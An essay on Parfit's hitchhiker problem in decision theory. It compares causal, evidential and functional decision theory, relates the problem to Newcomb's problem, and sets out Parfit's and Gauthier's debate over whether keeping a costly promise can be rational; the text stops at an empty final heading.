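# Parfit's hitchhiker: should an agent be predictably trustworthy?

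## The problem, and why causal and evidential decision theory do not pay

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. A traveller is stuck in a desert with no money on her. A driver would take her to the city for a fee, but she can only promise to pay on arrival, when paying will gain her nothing. The driver is good at telling whether people mean their promises, and leaves behind anyone who doesn't. The British philosopher Derek Parfit published the original case in 1984. Decision theorists still argue over it because, on the two best-known theories of rational choice, the traveller should keep her money once she reaches the city. The driver will therefore probably leave behind a traveller who follows either theory.

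The driver stops and asks the hitchhiker whether she will pay when they reach the city. The driver watches her face and listens to her voice as she answers, and lets her in only if the driver believes she will actually pay. If she gets in, then some hours later she is safe in the city beside a cash machine, free to hand over the money or walk off. Nothing she does there can change whether she got the ride, but the driver's decision to give it depended on a belief about this very choice, and the driver is rarely wrong.

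### Three versions of the story

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tells the story in the first person, and the narrator is a stranded driver rather than a hitchhiker. His car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home, payable when they arrive. He is "transparent", meaning that he cannot deceive anyone, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him. He knows that he would break the promise, and the stranger can tell, so he gets no lift and loses only a comfortable night.

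Parfit was examining the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person one supremely rational aim: that his own life go as well as possible for him. He wanted an example of someone who does badly by that standard even though each of his choices meets it. His earlier example was Kate, a writer who works herself into exhaustion and depression because she cares so much about her books, but who would find the work dull if she cared less. That example persuades only readers who measure a life by how happy it is. Readers who measure it by how far the person's desires are fulfilled can reply that Kate is getting what she most wants, so Parfit offers the desert case to persuade them.

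Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retold the story in an online essay, *Timeless Decision Theory*. In his version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading microexpressions, which are facial expressions too brief for most people to notice. The traveller is running out of water and will die if Ekman leaves her. Both are perfectly selfish and reason perfectly about games. Ekman wants $100 from a cash machine in return for the ride. The traveller agrees, but Ekman tells her that she is lying and drives off. By being untrustworthy, she loses far more than the fare. Ekman detects the lie through his own skill, whereas in Parfit's version a peculiarity of the traveller gives it away. Skill comes in degrees, so one can ask how much of it the driver needs.

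In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assume that the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, the fare is $1,000, and being left to die is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. The dollars stand for utility, a measure of how much the agent wants an outcome, so it doesn't matter how rich she is or how much pleasure money would buy her. If being left counts as 0, a hitchhiker who gets the ride ends with $999,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she does not. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the same amounts but counts being left as minus $1,000,000. This shifts every outcome by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same.

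### What the story leaves out

The hitchhiker saves $1,000 by refusing to pay once she reaches the city. If refusing had other consequences with an expected cost to her of more than $1,000, paying would be in her self-interest. Every theory discussed here would then recommend paying, the driver would predict that she would pay, and she would get her ride. So the puzzle arises only if refusing has no such consequences.

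The obvious incentive to pay is a law court. If the driver could sue and recover the fare and legal costs, she would save nothing by refusing, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the driver cannot enforce the promise. She would also pay to protect her reputation if the driver told the town and people there then declined to deal with her in ways that cost her more than $1,000. Repeat meetings matter even more. Suppose she might break down in the same desert again, with this driver again her only hope, and he never picks up anyone who has cheated before. A future rescue is worth $999,000 to her after the fare, so a chance of just over one in a thousand that she will need one outweighs the $1,000 she would keep by refusing.

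*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) includes a theorem that institutions such as repetition can make it rational to comply with a contract. The paper also considers a single episode with no institutions, and finds that compliance is still rational in an intuitive sense, because nobody who knows that an agent breaks contracts will enter one with her. The hitchhiker is in this second situation, which is the hard case because the usual explanations of why people keep their word do not apply.

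Gratitude would also dissolve the puzzle, by changing what she wants. If she would give up more than $1,000 to avoid the shame of cheating her rescuer, or if the driver's welfare mattered to her that much, paying would be no sacrifice. The puzzle therefore has to stipulate that paying leaves her $1,000 worse off even after all such feelings are counted. This is probably the hardest stipulation to keep in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people lose sight of it when they judge the case, because a refuser betrays someone who has just saved her life. They note that some philosophers who would pay the driver make the opposite choice in a puzzle with the same structure and no victim. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), an analysis of related problems, rules out legal penalties and future dealings by making its two agents embezzlers, each about to flee to a different country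 with no extradition treaty. It also states that moral considerations should not bias the judgement of what is rational for them.

The problem requires two further conditions. The driver must want the fare, since a kind driver would take her anyway. The hitchhiker must also have no means of precommitment, a step taken beforehand that binds a later act. Parfit's narrator cannot pay at the roadside, leave a deposit or sign a binding agreement. If she could, the driver would not need to judge from her face whether she will pay later.

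### The choice in the city

Decision theorists usually score an act by its expected utility. They multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Parfit gives the example of an act with a nine in ten chance of bringing some benefit B and a one in ten chance of causing a loss twice as large. Its expected utility is 0.9B − 0.2B = 0.7B.

The probabilities have to be those that hold *if* the agent does the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the point with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and wasted effort if he is going to fail, and so concludes that he should not study. He has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing. Writing a for the act, x for everything the agent has observed so far, o for an outcome and U(o) for its utility, the general rule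 is to choose the act with the highest value of

EU(a) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o if a, given x) × U(o).

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that much. They disagree about the "if".

Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) use the ordinary conditional probability P(o | x, a) in the formula. This is the probability of outcome o given that the agent has observed x and does a. On this view, the agent should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything she already knows.

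Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) object that one event can be evidence for another without causing it. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss does not affect the second. They want the agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best. In a 1972 letter, Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of the statement that if the agent *were* to do the act, the outcome *would* follow. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978 and distinguished an act's value as news from its efficacy. Yudkowsky and Soares write the probability as P(o | x, do(a)), using an operator due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply do(a), the agent sets her act to a in her model of the world, works out the causal effects, and leaves everything else unchanged.

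Now put the hitchhiker at the cash machine. Her observation x is that she is in the city.

On CDT she reasons that the driver picked her up this morning and that nothing she does now can undo it. Setting her act to "pay" leaves the ride where it was and takes $1,000 from her. Setting it to "refuse" leaves the ride where it was and takes nothing. So

EU(pay) = P(rescued | in the city, do(pay)) × 999,000 = 1 × 999,000 = 999,000

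EU(refuse) = P(rescued | in the city, do(refuse)) × 1,000,000 = 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000

and she refuses.

An evidential decision theorist gets the same figures by different reasoning. She asks what she would learn from finding that she had paid. This would be good news if it were evidence that the driver had rescued her, but she already knows that, so she would learn only that she is $1,000 poorer. P(rescued | in the city, pay) and P(rescued | in the city, refuse) are both 1, so paying again scores 999,000 and refusing scores 1,000,000, and she too refuses.

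The evidential calculation has a small loophole. A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero, so Yudkowsky and Soares drop from the comparison any act that the agent is certain she will not do. An EDT hitchhiker who was already certain that she would pay could not evaluate refusing, and would pay by default. This is a weak defence of EDT, because the same kind of certainty could lead her to do almost anything, and nothing in the theory explains why she should start out with it. A hitchhiker with even slight doubts about what she will do will make the calculation and keep the money.

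### Newcomb's problem, and what arriving does to the evidence

It is surprising that EDT and CDT agree here, because they disagree about Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle about prediction. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box holding $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares again assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

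| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist compares the two acts while holding the contents of the closed box fixed. The predictor has already acted, so the box is either full or empty, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. If f is her probability that the closed box is full, taking one box has an expected value of f × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value exactly $1,000 higher, whatever f is, so she takes both. For an evidential decision theorist, f depends on the act. Given that she takes one box, the closed box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Given that she takes both, it is only 1% likely to be full, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000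 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. She therefore takes one box.

So EDT can recommend that an agent pass up $1,000 because of what a good predictor would have predicted about her. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce that shows why EDT does not recommend paying in the city. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. He says that last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would turn this offer down. An evidential decision theorist turns it down, because doing so is excellent evidence about a balance she has not yet seen. If she had already checked the balance and found the million there, turning down the $1,000 would give her no further evidence about it, and she would take the cash.

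When the hitchhiker reaches the city, she learns that the driver decided to take her. EDT then stops giving weight to the connection between her act and the driver's prediction of it. CDT gives that connection no weight whether or not she knows what the driver decided. The two theories agree that she should not pay in the city only because she knows she is there.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the million before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares regard leaving the $1,000 in this version as exactly equivalent to paying the driver. Greene warns that "transparent" has two uses in this literature. In Newcomb's problem it means that the agent can see into the boxes, whereas Parfit's traveller is transparent because other people can tell what he intends.

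### Back at the roadside

When the driver asks whether she will pay, a hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT can work through the reasoning of the last few paragraphs and see that she will refuse at the cash machine. She may still say yes, as Yudkowsky's traveller does, but she cannot say it sincerely, and the driver almost always notices and leaves. She ends with nothing instead of the $999,000 on offer. The driver also misses out on a fare that the hitchhiker would willingly have owed.

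Parfit rejects the objection that the hitchhiker could save her life by simply deciding, at the roadside, to keep her promise. He argues that a person cannot decide to do something that she knows she will not do. If the hitchhiker knows that she never does what will be worse for her, and that paying will be worse for her once she is in the city, then she knows that she will not pay, and at the roadside she can at best wish to. If she *can* decide to pay, it is because she believes she will not be so strictly self-interested when the time comes. Parfit also assumes that she would believe this only if it were true. In that case she is already a different sort of person from the one in the story, and the driver will take her.

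The CDT hitchhiker calculates correctly in the city and predicts her own behaviour correctly at the roadside. Oddly, though, CDT itself favours committing herself to pay while she is still at the roadside. She would take a pill that would make her pay on arrival, because taking it would cause the driver to believe her and would gain her $1,000,000 for $1,000. Once in the city, she would follow the same theory and take an antidote if there were one. Yudkowsky and Soares count this seriously against CDT because they expect a correct theory of choice to endorse its own use, whereas an agent who follows CDT wants to stop following it as soon as she sees a problem like this coming. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept the reversal and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

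### Faring well and choosing rationally

One argument for paying is that people who would pay get rides, while people who would refuse mostly do not. David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, addressed the same argument about Newcomb's problem in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that one-boxers, who have their millions, taunt two-boxers for being so clever and so poor. He replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had reserved the riches "for the irrational" before they chose. Lewis did not think that this ought to move a convinced one-boxer, and he called the argument a standoff.

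A causal decision theorist can likewise argue that the driver rescues people who will later throw away $1,000, but that this does not make throwing it away sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conciliatory form of this position for Newcomb's problem, on which it is rational to cultivate the disposition to take one box, although the act of taking one box remains irrational. Parfit reaches a similar conclusion about promises. Evidential decision theorists are in a worse position than in Newcomb's problem, where they could taunt causal decision theorists for ending up poorer. When agents have already seen what the predictor did, evidential decision theorists do no better than causal ones, and Greene points out that in a world of such problems both groups end up poor.

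Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory has the hitchhiker pay, reject the charge that predictors like Newcomb's reward irrationality. They grant that one can always invent a problem that favours a silly rule. For example, a predictor might give money only to people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, which would not be a good reason to adopt that rule. But that predictor rewards a way of reasoning, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do. The driver likewise gives a ride to anyone who will pay, whether they would pay out of honour, habit or some theory of rational choice. This seems a fair answer to the complaint that the driver rewards irrationality, but it does not show that paying is rational for someone who already has the ride.

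Greene describes the dispute as one about what to vary in an experiment. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything that the act does not cause, we compare hitchhikers who have already reached the city, and those who refuse to pay finish $1,000 ahead of those who pay. If we instead vary the decision theory that people hold when they enter the desert, those whose theory leads them to pay mostly reach the city, and the others mostly do not. Both results are correct, and both sides can accept them. There is therefore little doubt that agents who would pay fare better, at least with a driver this perceptive. To conclude that paying is rational for a woman already standing at the cash machine, we need the further premise that an act is rational whenever it flows from the disposition that is most beneficial to have. Parfit denied that premise, and the philosopher David Gauthier defended a version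 of it.

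## Parfit and Gauthier on whether keeping the promise is rational

Parfit and Gauthier both accept that a traveller who will do whatever is best for her in the city cannot sincerely promise to pay, that a perceptive driver will notice this, and that she would have done better as someone who keeps her word. They disagree about whether paying is rational once she reaches the city. Parfit thinks it can be rational to make oneself someone who pays and yet irrational to pay. Gauthier thinks that if it is rational to be such a person, it is also rational to pay.

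### How a theory can leave its followers worse off

Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory S. He derives two claims from its single aim, the person's own good. The first is that it is irrational for anyone to do what she believes will be worse for her, and the second is that the supremely rational disposition is to be never self-denying. The desert case seems to count heavily against S, because a hitchhiker with this disposition ends with nothing, while one with a less rational disposition ends with $999,000.

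Parfit calls S "indirectly individually self-defeating" because of this feature. A theory is self-defeating in this way when a person who tries to achieve the aims it sets for her achieves them less well as a result. This can happen through incompetence, as when someone steals whenever she expects to get away with it and keeps landing in prison, but that is a fault in her and no objection to S. Parfit is interested in cases where a person never picks an act that is worse for her than some alternative, and still does badly because of what she is like. The hitchhiker makes no mistake at the roadside, but the driver reads her face and leaves before she has any useful choice to make.

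Parfit denies that S fails by its own standard here. On S, being rational matters only so far as it makes her life go better. If being never self-denying will strand her in the desert, then on S she has no reason to be like that, however rational the disposition may be. If she could change herself, by practice or with a pill, it would be irrational for her not to, and the bad result would come from disregarding S. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor whose advice nobody would blame if a patient refused to move to a healthier climate and died.

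The comparison works less well for a hitchhiker who cannot change. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's book, Robert Adams (1989) considers people who try to stop being never self-denying and find that they can't. They have acted as rationally as anyone could and have the disposition that S ranks highest, so by the standards of S they are as rational as possible, and for that reason their lives go worse than the lives of less rational people. Adams thinks this does show that S fails in its own terms. He suspects Parfit would reply that a theory should be judged only on the acts it commends, but he sees no good reason for that restriction, since we also assess people's desires and dispositions. His objection to S's claim about dispositions seems right. But a defender of S could drop that claim and keep the one about acts, which is enough to make paying the driver irrational.

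### The man who drinks the drug

S therefore implies, oddly, that it would be rational for the hitchhiker to make herself trustworthy at the roadside but irrational for her to act as a trustworthy person does once she is in the city. Parfit defends this implication with a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the uses of irrationality in bargaining.

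A robber breaks into the narrator's house, hears him calling the police, and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The robber says he will start shooting the narrator's children one by one unless he has the gold within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. Handing over the gold would be irrational, because the robber would probably then kill the whole family to stop them from reporting his car. Ignoring the threat would also be irrational, because he would probably shoot one child to show that he meant it. But the narrator has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, and he is unlikely to write down a number plate in this state, so the robber has little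 reason to kill anyone and good reason to leave.

Parfit thinks that any plausible theory would count drinking the drug as rational, but what the narrator does afterwards is plainly irrational. Many people find it natural to think that if it is rational for someone to give himself a motive, and would be irrational for him to get rid of it, then it cannot be irrational for him to act on it. The case is a counterexample to this principle. While the robber is in the house, the narrator's madness meets both conditions, but acting on it is still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

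A hitchhiker who has made herself trustworthy can describe her payment in the same way. It is irrational on S, but it comes from a motive that it was rational to acquire, so she need not regard herself as an irrational person. Kate, the writer who overworks, defends herself this way in the book. Her occasional irrational acts result from having the motives that are best for her, and the benefit of those motives outweighs the harm. The hitchhiker's motive costs her $1,000 and brings her a benefit of $1,000,000.

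One might object that a theory of rationality cannot be correct if it leaves someone no way to act rationally throughout. The hitchhiker must either fail to change herself, which is irrational, or change herself and later pay, which is also irrational. Parfit replies that any plausible theory has the same result in the robbery case. The narrator acts irrationally at once if he doesn't drink the drug, and a minute later if he does.

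### Parfit's dilemma about S

In the argument so far, the hitchhiker changes her motives but keeps her beliefs about what is rational. This may not work, either because nobody can be reliably disposed to do what she thinks irrational or because the driver will trust only a passenger who thinks promises are worth keeping. In that case she must come to believe that it is rational to keep a promise even when she knows that doing so will be worse for her. People usually can't adopt a belief just because it would be useful, so Parfit imagines them hiring hypnotists, who must also make them forget the treatment. According to S, hiring the hypnotist would be rational.

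Some philosophers argue that if even the theory of self-interest favours believing that promise-keeping is rational, then promise-keeping must be rational. If sound, this argument would extend to many other moral duties and show that moral reasons can outweigh self-interested ones. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought the conflict between these two kinds of reasons was the deepest problem in ethics.

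Parfit argues that S cannot support the new belief, whether S is true or false. If S is true, the belief is false, because S implies that it is irrational to keep a promise at one's own expense. If S is false, the belief may be true, but it gains no support from a false theory that implies we should hold it. A false theory might imply that we should make ourselves believe that the earth is flat, and this would not show that the earth is flat.

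This argument seems sound, but it only removes one route to the conclusion that paying is rational, and Parfit himself says that there may be other grounds for that conclusion. He also accepts that if everyone were transparent, S might imply that everyone should stop believing S. Many people would regard this as a reason to give S up. Parfit calls such a theory "self-effacing" and thinks that it could still be the best theory, because a theory should be judged by whether it is true, not by whether it would be good for people to believe it.

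### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

Gauthier came to the problem through David Hume's eighteenth-century example of two neighbouring farmers. Their corn ripens on different days, but neither expects the other to return a day's help, so they don't help each other and both lose their harvests.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two kinds of people who might be in such a position. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the highest expected utility at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements that benefit her if she expects the others to keep them too, even when she would gain by breaking one. If other people can usually tell the two apart, they will make agreements only with the constrained maximiser, so she can expect to do better. With the standard numbers, a hitchhiker at the roadside can expect 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, if she is disposed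 to pay, and 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000, if she is disposed to refuse.

Parfit would accept these figures, but he rejects the next step, in which Gauthier assesses dispositions by their expected utility and counts an act as rational if it comes from the best disposition. The hitchhiker's payment is rational on this view because being disposed to pay is worth more than being disposed to refuse, even though the payment itself leaves her $1,000 poorer and brings her nothing.

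Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, points out that a disposition can be good for someone at one time and bad at another. Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. Parfit objected with the case of a man who reasonably acquired a habit of ignoring threats that is now about to get him killed. Gauthier then adopted a weaker rule, on which one must *still* have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better. Parfit replies that if the habit once saved the man's life, acquiring it was worthwhile on the whole, so even under the weaker rule he should keep to it and die. Parfit concludes that Gauthier ought to require that the disposition be good for the person when she acts on it.

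Whether the hitchhiker should pay depends on which of these rules we adopt. If the test is whether her trustworthy disposition was worth acquiring, she should pay, because acquiring it brought her $1,000,000 and will cost her $1,000. If the test is whether having the disposition is good for her now, she should refuse, because at the cash machine it only costs her money. Parfit grants that Gauthier's weaker rule has some appeal for promises, where it makes sense to talk of commitment, but he objects that the rule makes little sense for a man who is about to die for the sake of a habit.

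Parfit also argues that even Gauthier must think it rational to shed a disposition once it has become harmful. If it is irrational to keep a disposition, Parfit sees no reason why it must be rational to act on it. This argument is harder to apply to the hitchhiker, because if she would shed her trustworthiness on arrival, she would not pay, and a driver who could foresee this would not take her.

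### Is the payment like the drugged man's acts?

Gauthier replied that the narrator's crazy acts during the robbery were good for him, because they convinced the robber that threats were useless. So they were rational on any view. Parfit then changed the case so that the robber sees the narrator drink the drug and already knows what it does, which means the crazy behaviour achieves nothing further. The narrator burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. These acts have only bad effects, but on Gauthier's view they are rational because they come from a state that it is in the narrator's interests to be in. This is very hard to believe, as Parfit says.

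The revised case refutes the rule that an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. Paying the driver might still be rational for that reason, because it differs from the drugged man's acts in two relevant ways.

The hitchhiker is sane and could explain her choice. She knows where she is, what she promised and what paying will cost her. But the drugged man is trying to frustrate his own aims. Someone could reasonably hold that an act inherits the merit of a useful disposition only when the person is thinking clearly about how to get what she wants. That rule would cover the hitchhiker and exclude the drugged man.

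The payment is also more closely connected with the benefit. Parfit calls the acts that result from a useful disposition "unwelcome side-effects", since the good comes from the disposition and the acts only do harm. This fits the burned manuscripts, because the robber doesn't care whether they burn and would have left just as quickly if the drugged man had sat still. But the driver wants his $1,000. Greene (2013) observes in *Rationality and Success* that a driver cares what his passenger believes only because it indicates whether she will pay. If he thought she would change her mind in the city, her present beliefs would not matter to him. That makes the payment look more like the price of the ride than a side effect.

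Parfit can still reply that once she is in the city, the ride no longer depends on whether she pays. If she was sincere in the desert and changes her mind at the cash machine, she gets the ride and keeps the money. This is true if we consider only what her act can cause. Causal decision theory and its rivals already disagree about whether we should consider anything else, and the robbery case cannot settle that disagreement.

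### The test of 1994

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier assessed the rationality of ways of deliberating instead of dispositions. He now held that a way of deliberating is rational if using it does the most to make one's life go well, counting both the acts it makes possible and the acts it selects. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it. The drugged man hardly deliberates, so his case bears less directly on this version of Gauthier's view. Parfit's later reply to Gauthier does not address this version because Parfit finished the reply in 1994 and did not take Gauthier's newest work into account.

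Gauthier's example, which he had often used before, is a version of Hume's story. A farmer needs a neighbour's help with next week's harvest, and the neighbour will want help in return a week later, just before the farmer sells up and retires to Florida. The farmer is a poor liar and the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. Gauthier writes of an "assurance" rather than a promise to keep morality out of the discussion. To give a sincere assurance, the farmer must believe that he will act on it. He cannot believe this if he knows that he is rational and will have sufficient reason not to help. Parfit makes the same point when he argues that one cannot simply decide to keep the promise.

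The new theory needs a test for which assurances a rational person will honour. Gauthier calls an act "intentionally compatible" with what someone has already done if she could have done all of it while consciously intending that act. Refusing to pay is not intentionally compatible with a sincere promise to pay, because nobody can promise sincerely while intending to refuse.

Gauthier first considers allowing only acts that are compatible with everything the agent has done, but this is too strict. Suppose she promises to meet someone tomorrow come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting hardly matters to the other person, it would be absurd to call breaking the promise irrational. Gauthier then tries requiring compatibility only with earlier acts that were themselves rational, which is too lax. Suppose she offers $100 for an object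 when she should have realised that the owner would take $50. Because her offer was irrational, she could accept the object and rationally pay nothing. A seller who knew she thought like this would refuse to deal with her, and she would lose a purchase worth $100 to her.

His solution is for her to compare two outcomes when the time comes to act. The first is how well her life will go if she does the best thing compatible with her assurance. The second is how well it would have gone if she had never given that assurance or any other. If keeping the assurance leaves her at least as well off, she keeps it. If it leaves her worse off, the assurance has turned out to be foolish, and she may do whatever is best for her now.

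The hitchhiker passes the test easily. If she pays, she ends with $999,000. Without a sincere assurance, she could at best have bluffed, and a driver who is 99% accurate would have believed her one time in a hundred, for an expected value of $10,000. Keeping her word leaves her far better off than never having given it, so she pays. The comparison does not include the $1,000,000 she would have if she refused. She would also have to pay if she learned that the driver would have accepted $500, because even this poor bargain is much better than none.

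The test has some less expected results. Suppose she hears on arrival that a rescue party reached her car an hour after she left and would have brought her home for free. Ignoring the hour's wait, she would have ended with $1,000,000 if she had promised nothing, so the promise has proved foolish and she may keep the fare. A driver who wants his money would therefore have to consider what his passenger might learn on the way, as well as whether she means what she says. Or suppose that she lied at the roadside and was lucky enough to get the ride. She could say yes while intending to refuse, so refusing is compatible with everything she has done. The test therefore allows her to refuse, and it requires payment only from a hitchhiker who meant her promise.

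Gauthier applies the same reasoning to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A rich scholar will put a million dollars into your account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin the next morning that would make you miserably ill for a day. He is very good at detecting intentions, and you do not have to drink the toxin to keep the money. Kavka and many others think drinking would be irrational, since by morning the money is either there or not. They think you will therefore have trouble forming the intention. Gauthier thinks a rational person would form the intention and drink.

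Gauthier asks his opponents to imagine that they could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouths that will deliver the toxin in the morning. If this would convince the scholar, they would surely agree to it for a million dollars. But deciding to drink the toxin earns the same million without the unpleasant night, so he argues that it must be a better means to the same end. An opponent can accept this and still hold that drinking is irrational, and that deciding to drink may therefore be impossible. Gauthier replies that, on this view, a rational person has to work around her own rationality to get what she wants. A causal decision theorist who would take a pill at the roadside to make herself pay in the city is in this position.

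### McClennen's resolute choice

Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He described an agent who compares whole plans, resolves on the best one, and later acts on it because she resolved to, which he called resolute choice. Riding and then paying is the hitchhiker's best plan among those the driver will let her begin. She resolves at the roadside to follow it, and in the city she pays because of that resolution, without a pill or a binding contract. In Greene's account, a resolute chooser differs from other maximisers only in sticking to a plan that was best when she adopted it.

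In Greene's general version of Gauthier's original idea, if it is best at some time to follow a plan that includes a later act, one should do that act when its time comes. This gives no answer until we say which time we are judging the plan from. The best plan includes paying if we judge before the driver makes up his mind, but a minute after he has decided to take her, the best plan is to ride and refuse to pay. McClennen settles this by judging a plan at the time when the agent actually resolves to follow it.

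The drawback, Greene points out, is that a person may have no chance to make a resolution. In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears about the prediction when she is offered the $1,000, so she has made no resolution, and under resolute choice she takes the money. We can change the desert case in the same way. The driver finds the traveller unconscious, judges from a diary in her bag whether she is the kind of person who would pay, and either takes her or leaves her. If she wakes in the city and hears the story, she has no promise to keep and no resolution to act on. A resolute chooser would refuse to pay, and so would a follower of Gauthier's 1994 test, since she has done nothing incompatible with refusing. A driver who could foresee this would have left either of them in the desert.

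Greene responds by dropping the requirement that the agent actually made a resolution. Under his theory, inceptive maximisation, an agent should follow the plan that would have been best at the beginning, even if she did not think of it then. The unconscious traveller would therefore pay, but she would not be honouring a commitment of her own. It is plausible that Parfit's hitchhiker should pay largely because she gave her word. Resolute choice is enough for the ordinary case, in which the driver asks and the hitchhiker answers.

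### Why the act should share the merit of the policy

According to these theories, a person does better if she can commit herself and follow through. Parfit agrees, so the theories still have to explain why following through is rational once she has received the benefit.

Gauthier's explanation starts from the idea that a person's reasons depend on her aim. If her aim is that her life go as well as possible, and she acts successfully on the reasons this aim gives her, she should expect her life to go as well as possible. On S, a hitchhiker who does exactly this ends up alone in the desert. Gauthier rejects the possible defence that she has still done as well as a rational person could, just as a bad liar does as well as a bad liar could. He argues that being rational, unlike being a bad liar, doesn't limit what she can do, because a rational person can do anything she would do if she had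 sufficient reason. Her rationality therefore can't excuse her doing badly. He concludes that if acting on what she takes to be her reasons predictably leads her to do worse than she could, she is mistaken about what her reasons are.

He also considers an opponent who says that the weight of the hitchhiker's reasons can change. At the roadside, she gives most weight to the fact that paying is part of the best available course of action, so she can promise sincerely. In the city, she gives most weight to the cost of paying, so she can refuse. Gauthier answers that this would work only if she didn't know the change was coming. If she knows at the roadside what will weigh most with her at the cash machine, she knows that she will refuse, so she cannot sincerely promise to pay.

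This is a good argument that a clear-headed person can make the promise only if she believes she will have sufficient reason to pay. Parfit can accept it and add that her belief is useful but false. To rule that out, Gauthier has to deny that acts are like beliefs. A belief has to meet a standard, truth, that doesn't depend on how useful it is to hold the belief. Gauthier's opponent supposes that acts have to meet a similar standard, that of being the best act available at the time. Gauthier says there is no such standard. He holds that an act is rational if rational deliberation supports it, and that deliberation is rational if it serves the agent's aim.

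Parfit thinks this gives usefulness too much weight. He notes that Gauthier himself imagines a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and concedes that the beliefs would be false whatever the reward. Bad reasoning would likewise remain bad if someone rewarded it. Parfit sees no reason to treat acts differently, so he does not count it as an objection to S that being rational is sometimes a misfortune.

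At this point neither Parfit nor Gauthier has any further argument from premises they both accept. Gauthier prefers his own account because he thinks we should not accept a self-defeating theory of deliberation when another is available that is not. Many people will find this attractive, but it would not persuade anyone who agrees with Parfit that the truth about rationality may be inconvenient. Gauthier also admits that his own account does not fully meet this standard. He concludes that, because people deliberate at different times and from different positions, no account of reasons can guarantee that someone who successfully acts on them will always expect her life to go as well as possible.

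Parfit neither shows nor tries to show that the hitchhiker would be irrational to pay. He argues later in *Reasons and Persons* that we should reject S, partly because other aims, such as achieving something or helping other people, can be just as rational as looking after oneself. A traveller who cared about keeping her word for its own sake could then rationally pay, even if doing so left her worse off. But the puzzle's dollar figures already include everything the hitchhiker wants, so if she stands to lose $1,000 by paying, she cannot use this defence.

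## How a face can reveal a choice not yet made

In Parfit's story and its later versions, the driver can usually tell at the roadside whether the hitchhiker will pay after the ride. The driver responds only to things that have already happened, so her later payment does not cause the earlier ride.

When the driver asks whether she will pay, she predicts what she will do at the cash machine. She knows what she wants and roughly how she makes decisions. She also knows that by then she will be safe and the driver won't be able to make her pay. If she predicts that she will refuse but says yes, she knows she is lying. A blush or a change in her voice gives her away, and the driver leaves. Each of these steps causes the next, and her choice in the city comes too late to cause any of them.

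The choice is still connected with the ride, because her forecast and her choice have a common source. Suppose she reasons at the roadside that paying will gain her nothing once she has arrived, so she will keep the money. At the cash machine she will have the same wants and face the facts she foresaw, so she will probably reason her way to the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a predictor's model of her to two calculators doing the same sum on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one answer can be fairly sure of the other. They call this subjunctive dependence, and their own decision theory relies on it. Their predictor has to build the model, whereas the hitchhiker does this work herself by predicting her own choice, and the driver only has to read the result.

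Her opinion about what is rational therefore matters hours before she acts on it. Gauthier observes that someone who thinks an act is irrational can still do it, but may be unable to take an earlier step that depends on it, such as sincerely promising to pay.

### Sincerity and prediction

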